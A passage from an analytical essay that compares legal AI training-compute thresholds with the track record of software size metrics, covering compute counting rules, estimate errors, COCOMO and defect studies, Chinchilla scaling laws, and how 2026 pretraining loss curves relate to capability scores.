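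The EU and California give every operation the same weight, whatever its precision. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California's definition, which the California Department of Technology is now reviewing, also counts operations on integers (whole numbers). Read literally, the EU's rule would miss a model trained mostly with integer arithmetic. Park advised against adding physical lines to logical statements because they are different units. A total that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit operations has a milder form of the same problem.

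**Failed runs.** If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations on a failed run, discards the result, and then trains a model successfully with 9 × 10^25, the total exceeds California's threshold only if the failed run counts. California's law refers to "the original training run" and later changes, which seems to exclude the failed run. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and it is debatable whether an abandoned run fits that description.

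**Synthetic data and teacher models.** Developers often train a model on text generated by another model. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training. Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by Llama 3.1 405B.

| What the company counts | Total operations |
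|---|---|
| Training the small model | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus writing the synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The last total is about 55 times the first and is the only one above 10^25. Recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data but doesn't list the training of the model that generates it. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a company could train a large teacher, never sell it in the EU, and use it to produce a nearly as capable student below the threshold. He adds that this may not work, because the EU can classify a model on other grounds. Counting the teacher in full also has a drawback, because the same training compute could then be added to the totals of a hundred small models.

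Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

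The argument from size is weaker now because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which is also harder to count. The model generates many trial answers, using about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on some of them, using about six more. Chips tend to have lower utilisation during generation, so a hardware estimate that assumes the usual utilisation for training will be too high.

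The EU and California have settled some of these questions:

| Question | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | All floating-point operations count equally | All floating-point and integer operations count equally |
| Failed runs | Not listed in Recital 111 | Not listed, and the wording seems to exclude them |
| Synthetic data | Counts | Not listed |
| Training a teacher model | Not listed in Recital 111 | Not listed |
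| Post-training | Counts | Counts |

### How accurate outside estimates are

Most leading developers no longer publish enough for an outsider to use either formula directly. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models, grades its estimates by confidence. It expects its "confident" figures to be within about a factor of 3 of the truth, its "likely" figures within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within about 30. Even with a confident estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, which leaves it unclear whether the model crosses the threshold in California's law.

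Such estimates can be wrong. Nesov guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26, including post-training. The company didn't name the models, so it is an inference that they included the Opus 4 models, but Nesov accepted it and revised the guess.

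The old guess was about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, so the formula gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or 3 × 10^26. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7 × 10^25. Nesov also halved the hardware estimate, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000, and now assumes 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the operations again. None of these corrections is very large by itself, but together they reduce the total by a factor of four and move the models from above California's threshold to below it.

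Even less information is often available for newer models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that training Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations, based on the company's total computing capacity. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, quotes the guess but found no reliable estimates for recent models to check it against.

### Is compute easier to count?

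For a developer, the operations in an ordinary training run are easier to count than function points. The count doesn't depend on judgments such as whether a table of prices is one file or two, and better records will reduce its error. Lines of code are even easier to count once a team has set its rules, because a program can do the counting.

Of the three measures, compute depends most on what is included in the count. The choice of counting rule changed the measured size of the C function by a factor of 3.5 at most, while including the synthetic data and the teacher made the small model's total compute about 55 times larger. A difference that large can move a model past several thresholds, whereas a 30% error affects only models close to one.

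Legislators could fix much of this with the kind of form that Park designed. He advised people to report disputed items separately, so that others could include them or leave them out. A developer could do the same with pretraining, post-training, synthetic data, failed runs and teacher models. Regulators could then change what belongs in the total without discarding the old figures.

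## What software size predicted and what it did not

A program's size has predicted its cost and total number of defects fairly well, as long as people fitted their formulas to their own past projects. Size has been a poor predictor of a program's value, and researchers have hardly ever tested whether it predicts harm.

### Effort

Serious work on cost formulas began with a 1965 study that recorded 104 attributes of 169 projects, according to Boehm's *Software development cost estimation approaches*. The best-known formula to come out of this research is COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. Its basic form is:

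effort = a × KLOC^b

Effort is measured in staff-months, and one staff-month is one person's work for a month. The constant a sets the general level of effort, and b sets how fast effort grows with size. If b is 1, doubling the program's size doubles the effort. In practice b is usually a little above 1, so each line takes more effort in a larger program.

Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* quotes figures from Steve McConnell, a writer on software estimation. At average industry productivity, a 10,000-line system takes 13.5 staff-months and a 100,000-line system takes 170, more than the 135 that proportional growth would give. Fitting effort = a × size^b to those two points, with size in thousands of lines, gives a = 1.07 and b = 1.10. A 50,000-line system should take 1.07 × 50^1.10, or about 79 staff-months.

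The estimate depends heavily on the constants. For 100,000 lines, Boehm's 1981 values give about 300 staff-months for a small team doing familiar work (a = 2.4, b = 1.05) and about 900 for software that has to fit tight hardware and operating constraints (a = 3.6, b = 1.20), compared with McConnell's 170.

*An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (Kemerer, 1986) tested COCOMO and three other models on 15 finished projects from one consulting firm. Most were business systems written in COBOL, and the average size was about 200,000 lines. The average gap between estimated and actual effort ranged from 85% to 772% of actual effort, depending on the model, and many errors were around 500% to 600%. An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so the worst models' estimates were mostly several times too high.

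Kemerer then fitted a straight line relating each model's estimates to the firm's actual figures, and the best model accounted for 88% of the variation in effort between projects. A model can improve this much if its estimates are in proportion to the actual figures but on the wrong scale. Suppose three projects took 10, 20 and 40 staff-months, and a model estimated 60, 120 and 240. Its average error would be 500%, but dividing by six would make every estimate exact.

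The 88% figure is inflated because Kemerer fitted the regression lines and tested them on the same 15 projects. He also used line counts from finished programs rather than guesses from specifications, which were off by 64% on average in the experiment with 16 projects. If b is 1.10, a size guess that is 64% too high makes the effort estimate 72% too high.

The two models that didn't use line counts had smaller errors before fitting, probably because their designers had also worked on business systems. Boehm's team later accepted in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* that the original COCOMO suited custom software built to a specification and had increasing trouble with business software.

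### Defects

In 2000, Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson published the best-known test of whether size predicts defects. They compared the size of modules from two releases of a large telecommunications system with the faults that testers and customers found in each module.

In the first release, 20% of the modules contained 60% of the faults found before release, and 10% contained all of those found afterwards. Module size does not explain this concentration, because the first group made up only 30% of the code and the second only 12%. In his summary, *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, Fenton calls lines of code a reasonable predictor of the number of faults in a module but a very poor predictor of faults per thousand lines. Cyclomatic complexity was no better a predictor than lines of code.

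Modules with no faults after release accounted for 93% of the pre-release faults in one version and 77% in the other. Fenton's explanation is that a high count before release may be a sign of thorough testing. If so, managers who judged modules by defects per thousand lines during testing could have ranked the more reliable modules as worse.

Later studies did not find this reversal. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the work on three projects, and *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) repeated it on five releases of a mobile-network switch. In these eight cases, modules with no faults after release accounted for 2% to 36% of the faults found before release, so modules with many faults in testing tended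 to have faults afterwards too. The 2013 study counted only faults from tests at customers' sites as "after release", but including faults from daily use could only have lowered its percentages. Differences in how hard each module was tested might explain the disagreement, but neither the original study nor the 2007 one had data on this.

The later studies also found that size was a limited predictor of faults. The correlation between a module's line count and its total faults ranged from 0.05 to 0.62 in the 2007 study and from 0.06 to 0.37 in the 2013 study. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Even at 0.62, size accounts for less than two-fifths of the variation in faults between modules.

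Size predicts faults better for a whole release. Across the five releases of the switch, total faults ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 per thousand lines, so a manager could have expected between 170 and 430 faults in the next 100,000 lines. As with effort, managers needed local figures and could not safely have used those from a different product. Fenton and Ohlsson's system had about 6.5 faults per thousand lines, and one of the 2007 projects had 0.7.

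Researchers have also looked for the module length with the fewest defects per line. *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) lists studies with conflicting findings, including that density falls as small modules get longer, that it is lowest near a size of 200, and that size makes no significant difference. The fall in density may be partly arithmetic. If every module had four faults regardless of length, a 100-line module would have 40 per thousand lines and a 1,000-line module would have 4. A company that limits module length on the basis of such a curve may be relying on an artifact of dividing by length.

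### Size as a hidden cause

Many programmers organise code into classes, each of which combines some data with the routines that work on it. Researchers invented metrics for classes, such as coupling, which is the number of other classes that a class is connected to. They found that classes with high scores had more faults. But a large class tends to score high on almost every metric, and it also has more code that could contain faults. Size is therefore a confounder, a third factor that produces a correlation between the scores and the faults.

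Here is an invented example with 200 classes.

| | High coupling | Low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Large classes | 48 of 80 faulty (60%) | 12 of 20 faulty (60%) |
| Small classes | 4 of 20 faulty (20%) | 16 of 80 faulty (20%) |
| All classes | 52 of 100 faulty (52%) | 28 of 100 faulty (28%) |

Overall, high coupling looks nearly twice as risky. Among classes of similar size, it makes no difference.

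El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel found this pattern in 174 classes from a telecommunications system, in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999, usually cited in its 2001 journal version). Tested one at a time, four metrics predicted which classes had faults that caused failures in use. One of them counts the methods that a call to the class can set off. An increase of one standard deviation in that count multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.84. Adding line count to the calculation lowered the figure to 0.73, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. None of the other metrics remained significant either.

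An analysis of 174 classes could easily miss a modest effect, particularly when the metrics correlate with size as closely as these did. El Emam and colleagues said their result did not settle the question. When they reanalysed another system, with 32 classes, and controlled for size, several design metrics still predicted defects.

Some researchers object to controlling for size at all. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, argued that size isn't a true confounder because it can't be measured any earlier than many of the design metrics. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) points out that adding a connection between classes usually takes extra lines, so it makes little sense to ask what more coupling would do at a fixed size. These objections matter much more to a designer deciding whether to reduce coupling than to a manager choosing which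 classes to inspect, because the manager gains nothing from a metric that only tracks the line count.

Yossi Gil and Gal Lalouche generalised the finding in 2017 across a large set of metrics. The more closely a metric followed size, the better it predicted, and most of its predictive power disappeared when they removed the effect of size. In his doctoral work, Lalouche (2017) used a statistical method that reduces many overlapping metrics to a few independent components. Only the component that amounted to size was consistent across projects, or even across versions of the same project.

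That conclusion now looks a little too strong. *Revisiting the Debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) studied about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects and how often programmers later changed them. It first reproduced the critics' result, then showed that the usual way of removing size, dividing by the number of lines, doesn't work. Cyclomatic complexity starts at 1 for any method, so a two-line method with no decisions scores higher per line (0.5) than a 20-line method with three decisions (0.2). When the researchers used regression to estimate the effects of size and complexity together, complexity metrics improved the predictions. How much they helped depended on the length of the methods and the kind of later change being predicted.

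### Cyclomatic complexity and line counts

Shepperd, who concluded in 1988 that cyclomatic complexity was often just a stand-in for lines of code, also had theoretical objections to it. Code with no decisions scores 1 whether it has two lines or two thousand. A decision nested inside four others counts the same as one that isn't nested. And dividing a program into modules raises its total score. A program with 20 decisions scores 21 as a single module, but four modules with five decisions each score 6 apiece, for a total of 24. This last objection applies to totals for whole programs, whereas McCabe's limit of 10 was for single modules.

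Shepperd also collected the published tests. Their clearest result was a strong correlation between complexity and line count, and in several tests line count was the better predictor. Two studies found fewer errors per thousand lines in more complex modules. But much of this evidence was weak, because several experiments used programs under 300 lines.

Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, had far more data, covering 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. A straight-line formula based on line count accounted for only 40% of the variation in complexity in Java and 44% in C. Most of the 33 earlier papers they reviewed had reported more than 50%, and some more than 90%.

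Part of the difference arises because many of the earlier studies totalled complexity over whole files. A file with 50 methods has more lines and more decisions than a file with five, so the totals rise together even if lines and decisions are only loosely related within a single method.

Line count was most weakly related to complexity in the longest code. Among the longest 1% of Java methods, those of 77 lines or more, it accounted for only 21% of the variation in complexity.

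Landman and colleagues conclude that complexity is not redundant with size. They compare the two metrics with each other but not with faults or costs, so their results show that complexity adds information but don't show whether that information is useful. The two metrics also rank methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for Java and 0.83 for C.

### Productivity and value

Managers who measure productivity in lines per month assume that an extra line is worth having. A 1981 study by Victor Basili and David Hutchens compared 19 programs written to the same specification. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Lines of code are useful*, the longer programs needed more changes before they worked. Since all 19 were meant to do the same job, the extra lines added work without adding value.

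Extra lines also cost money later, because somebody has to maintain them. In an example from Entropic Thoughts, a team spends a quarter of its time on maintenance. If its program doubles in size, maintenance takes half the team's time, and new work slows by a third.

The same essay counts regular contributors to 19 open-source projects and suggests that each 25,000 lines needs about one maintainer. That average is very rough, with figures ranging from one maintainer per 8,000 lines to one per 62,500. The number of contributors also depends on how popular a project is and how much new work is going on.

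Line count and value can still rise together. Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed large projects at IBM, distinguished in 1986 between essential complexity, which comes from the problem, and accidental complexity, which comes from how people solve it. Software that lands a rover on Mars can't be short, because the problem itself is complex. Entropic Thoughts argues that only essential complexity adds value, while both kinds add cost, and a line count doesn't separate them. If the ratio between the two stays steady, a programmer's monthly line count gives some indication of how much useful work got done. Goodhart's law suggests that the ratio won't stay steady for long once pay depends on the count.

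Comparing different teams is harder still. In Coding Horror's table, output on 100,000-line projects ranges from 1,000 to 20,000 lines per person per year, so size leaves a twentyfold difference unexplained. Average output also falls as projects grow, from 3,200 lines a year on a 10,000-line system to 2,000 on a million-line one. Ranking teams by lines per year therefore tends to put those on the largest systems lower, and a change of programming language can also change the ranking.

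Kemerer found that even the full cost models, which try to allow for such differences, did not capture the causes of productivity very well. Function points come closer to measuring value because they count what the user gets, but they include features that nobody uses, and his study tested them as a predictor of effort rather than value.

There is little direct evidence about the value of software. Companies record hours and faults, but it is much harder to work out what one program earned or saved.

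### The case for counting lines anyway

Basili and Hutchens called line count "the metric to beat" because it was easy to collect and they found nothing significantly better. In their 19 programs, it predicted the number of changes better than more complicated metrics. Entropic Thoughts also cites a 2007 study of more than 70,000 small C programs, in which line count predicted as well as the alternatives. The Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, concluded in 2023 that Halstead's and McCabe's metrics predicted no better than line count.

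McConnell considers lines of code a terrible measure of size, but he thinks the other measures are worse and recommends it as a starting point for estimates. In Pierce, Aranda and Wilson's *Software Engineering*, an exchange of letters, Aranda and Wilson write that a line count measures complexity as well as more sophisticated metrics do, but that this doesn't make the count itself something to improve, because a high count is only a symptom.

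This is a sound defence of line counts against other code metrics, but those metrics are a weak standard of comparison. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) concludes that many widely cited metrics don't appear to measure what they are supposed to.

Test results are a much stronger alternative to size as a predictor of faults. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the correlation between a module's faults in one stage of testing and its faults in the next was between 0.82 and 0.96. The correlation between its size and its pre-release faults was never above 0.35. A few modules with very many faults probably raised the correlations between test stages, but the gap is still large. However, test results aren't available until there is something to test.

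### Harm

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to find AI models that might cause serious harm. The most useful precedent would therefore be studies of whether software size predicts harm, but there are very few.

El Emam and colleagues did not record how serious each fault was. In their data, a fault that crashed a whole network counted the same as one that made the system misread an unusual address. They noted that most studies of code metrics have the same limitations.

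Counting faults is a poor substitute for measuring harm, because most faults rarely cause trouble. Fenton's summary cites 1984 work by Edward Adams, who found that a small proportion of the faults in released software caused most of the failures. The damage a failure does also depends on where the software runs. The same arithmetic mistake might overcharge a customer for a parcel or give a hospital patient the wrong dose.

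Galinac Grbac and colleagues mention one exception, a study of NASA projects that took severity into account. How well code metrics predicted faults in those projects depended greatly on the faults' severity, so a metric that predicts faults in general may not predict the dangerous ones.

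## What training compute predicts, and how scaling laws differ from software size

Training compute predicts a language model's pretraining loss very well. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lawmakers worry about harm, which is several steps removed from loss. A lower loss has to bring greater general capability, some of that capability has to be dangerous, and then either a person using the model or the model itself has to do damage. Researchers have measured in detail how compute affects loss and have partly measured how loss affects general capability, but claims about the later steps rest mostly on argument.

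### Pretraining loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability. If "chocolate" gets a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 1 it is zero.

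Averaging this over text that the model did not see in training gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the correct token. A model with a low loss is good at guessing the next token, but the loss doesn't measure whether it can do useful tasks such as fixing a program or planning an experiment.

### The formula and its corrections

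Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a power law as a developer increases parameters, data or compute, so each doubling of one of these lowers loss by the same percentage. The researchers concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model, and for two years developers built much larger models without adding much data.

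Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

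They also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the pretraining loss.
- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss from having a limited amount of data.
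- **A, B, α and β** are constants, which researchers find by training many models and fitting the curve.

The formula assumes that training uses each token only once. Training on repeated text takes as much compute as training on the same amount of new text but improves the model less. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), which applies the formula to models of recorded speech, describes a later version that accounts for repeated data.

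*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the 2022 paper and got different constants.

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Only the changes in E and β are statistically significant. B is five times larger, but its estimate is so imprecise that even a change of that size could be due to chance. The corrected constants also agree with the 2022 paper's advice to increase parameters and training data equally. The original constants did not quite match that advice, because they implied that data should grow faster than parameters.

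Fitting the curve still requires care. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts from every combination on a grid of guesses for the constants (4,500 for this formula), improves each one, and keeps the best result. It warns that quite different constants can fit the same training runs about equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) adds that the runs need to cover a wide range of ratios between tokens and parameters. If every run has the same ratio, researchers can't tell whether more tokens or more parameters reduced the loss.

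### What ten times more compute buys

The formula contains parameters and tokens but not compute. To bring compute in, suppose a developer has a fixed amount, C. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger model reduces A/N^α by about α percent, and the smaller dataset increases B/D^β by about β percent. The developer has found the best balance when these two effects cancel:

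α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In a balanced model, then, the two kinds of extra loss always have the same ratio, so they shrink by the same factor as compute grows. Call this factor s. Dividing A/N^α by s takes s^(1/α) times as many parameters, and dividing B/D^β by s takes s^(1/β) times as many tokens. Compute depends on parameters times tokens, so it has to grow by s^(1/α + 1/β). Turning this around gives loss as a function of compute:

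L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = 1 / (1/α + 1/β)

K is another constant. With the corrected exponents, 1/α is 2.88 and 1/β is 2.73, so γ is 1/5.61, or 0.178. Ten times as much compute divides the gap between the loss and its floor by 10^0.178, or about 1.5, which removes about a third of the gap (30% with the 2022 constants). Halving the gap takes 49 times as much compute.

Here are the results for the thresholds in current law, with 10^24 added for comparison.

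| Training compute | Gap above the floor | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | 0.215 | 2.03 | 13.1% |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.96 | 14.1% |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 0.095 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) | 0.063 | 1.88 | 15.3% |

These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on DeepMind's data and methods from 2022 and extrapolate far beyond the models in the fit. At 10^26 operations, the formula's ideal model has about a trillion parameters, about 60 times as many as the largest model in the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such curves as holding over large but finite ranges.

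Training a model at California's threshold rather than the EU's systemic-risk threshold costs tens of millions of dollars more and reduces the loss by only 0.032. The loss is an average, so it doesn't show which tokens improved. Most tokens are easy, and the gains may be concentrated in a few hard ones. Over 1,000 tokens, the reduction adds up to 32. If all of it came from 20 hard tokens, the loss on each would fall by 1.6, which would make the correct token about five times more probable.

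Compute can also be a misleading guide to loss when a developer balances it badly between parameters and training data. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, although they used similar amounts of compute. A well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with less than half of Chinchilla's compute.

### Why software never had such a law

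Software engineers had power laws, such as COCOMO, which predicts the work of writing a program from its size. But no fitted curve ever linked lines of code to how well a program worked.

One obstacle was that software had no common performance score. A payroll system and a flight controller do different jobs, so no single scale can show that one works 10% better than the other. Language models all do the same job during pretraining, and researchers can test them on the same text.

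Experiments are also far easier to run on models than on software projects. Hoffmann's team could train the same kind of model hundreds of times, changing only its size and the amount of data. Hiring programmers to write one product 400 times at different lengths would be too expensive. The closest equivalent was Basili and Hutchens's comparison of 19 programs written to one specification.

A programmer can add a thousand lines of code that never run, but extra parameters and tokens usually contribute something because training automatically adjusts all the parameters to reduce the same error.

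Scaling laws therefore fit their data much more closely than software cost models do. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss across one large collection of training runs. (The paper's revised formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting larger models, though it was barely better far outside the data.) Kemerer's best cost model accounted for 88% of the variation in effort, even after refitting. The comparison is slightly biased toward the scaling law because its training runs were controlled experiments, while Kemerer used real projects done for customers.

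Researchers still don't know why the law holds or what determines its exponents, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). The paper discusses a popular suggestion that the power law comes from patterns already present in text, such as a few words being very common and most being rare.

### Compute and test scores

Loss matters to a regulator only if it helps predict what models can do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* publishes scores for more than a hundred models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. We can compare these scores with training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, for models whose developers have disclosed both numbers.

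The list includes eleven Llama and Falcon models from 2023, made by Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, respectively. Among them, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of compute is about 0.90, and models trained with ten times more compute score about 12 points higher. Compute was therefore a good guide to test scores among models of similar design from the same year.

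It is a much worse guide across years and developers.

| Model | Date | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 94.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 113.6 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 111.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 136.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less pretraining compute than Falcon 180B and scored 25 points higher. At the 2023 rate, a gain that large would have required about a hundred times more compute. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than ten times as much compute. Some of the difference comes from better training methods and data, and some from post-training, which the compute column excludes. On these figures, the EU would presume systemic risk for Llama 3.1 405B but not for DeepSeek-V3.

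People who forecast capabilities have faced the same problem. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well models will perform as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some methods predict test scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a measure of general capability and derive the scores from that. The paper's own forecasts start from the release date, which contains no information about how a model works but is public and reflects every kind of progress at once.

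### The loss curves of 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders could rarely compare loss with capability for the leading models, because developers kept their losses secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore track loss as a shared measure of progress.

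Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on the charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

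| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

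Anthropic's losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's, although they look far better. The companies measured loss on different text, and OpenAI used its own code. They also divide text into tokens differently. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 6, but one divides it into four tokens and the other into six, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0.

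Within one company, capability does rise as loss falls over the long run. The news report gives both figures for ten Claude models from June 2024 to November 2026, and the correlation between them is −0.98. But almost everything about AI models improved over those years, and any two things that improve steadily will correlate.

Comparisons between models released closer together are more informative. The three Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a rule based on loss alone would have caught the weaker model first. A rule based on compute might well have done the same, since GPT-4.5's loss was lower because it was a larger model, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI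 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Pretraining loss and capability also improve at different rates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyses OpenAI's loss curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. Capability indices show no such acceleration in 2026. They accelerated in 2024, when the growth rate of the best Epoch score nearly doubled while OpenAI's loss hardly changed.

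Measurement problems could explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve's shape. Measurement problems would also explain little of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because post-training can raise a model's score without changing the base model's loss.

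### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader marks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The model may already have much of the knowledge it needs from pretraining, but it learns to use that knowledge well, for example by checking its work or trying another method when the first one fails. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer.

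This is a smaller problem for a legal threshold than for loss, because the EU and California compute totals include reinforcement learning. But the scaling law describes only pretraining, so it doesn't show how an operation spent on pretraining compares with one spent on reinforcement learning, and the legal totals count the two equally.

Training compute doesn't include inference. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16, a hundred times more, and may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

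A user can also run a model many times. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of completing a difficult task, and the user can easily tell when it has succeeded. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Breaking into a computer system can be such a task, because the attacker knows at once whether an attempt worked.

Models differ in how well they use the extra computation. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment and colleagues proposed this as a reason OpenAI's loss accelerated while the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on the note, explains that the tests behind the indices don't limit how much models write. A model can therefore score higher by making better use of long answers even if its loss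 stays the same. METR offers this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that AI laws rely on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the way to more capable models. He saw growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to inference instead. Companies did turn to inference, but pretraining has kept yielding improvements, judging by OpenAI's losses in 2026. It now contributes to progress alongside the methods that were expected to replace it.

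### From general to dangerous capability

A general score is an average over many tests, but the law is meant to address a few particular abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Individual abilities are harder to predict than the average, partly because tests usually mark answers right or wrong, while loss depends on the probabilities a model assigns.

Suppose two models answer a multiple-choice question with four options. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and each wrong answer less, so it answers correctly. The second gives the right answer 0.35 but one wrong answer 0.40, so it answers incorrectly even though its loss on the right answer is lower. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, a forecaster also needs to know how it spreads probability over the wrong answers, which the scaling law doesn't cover.

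Pachocki expects major new capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says current tests may not cover them. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the pace since February, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

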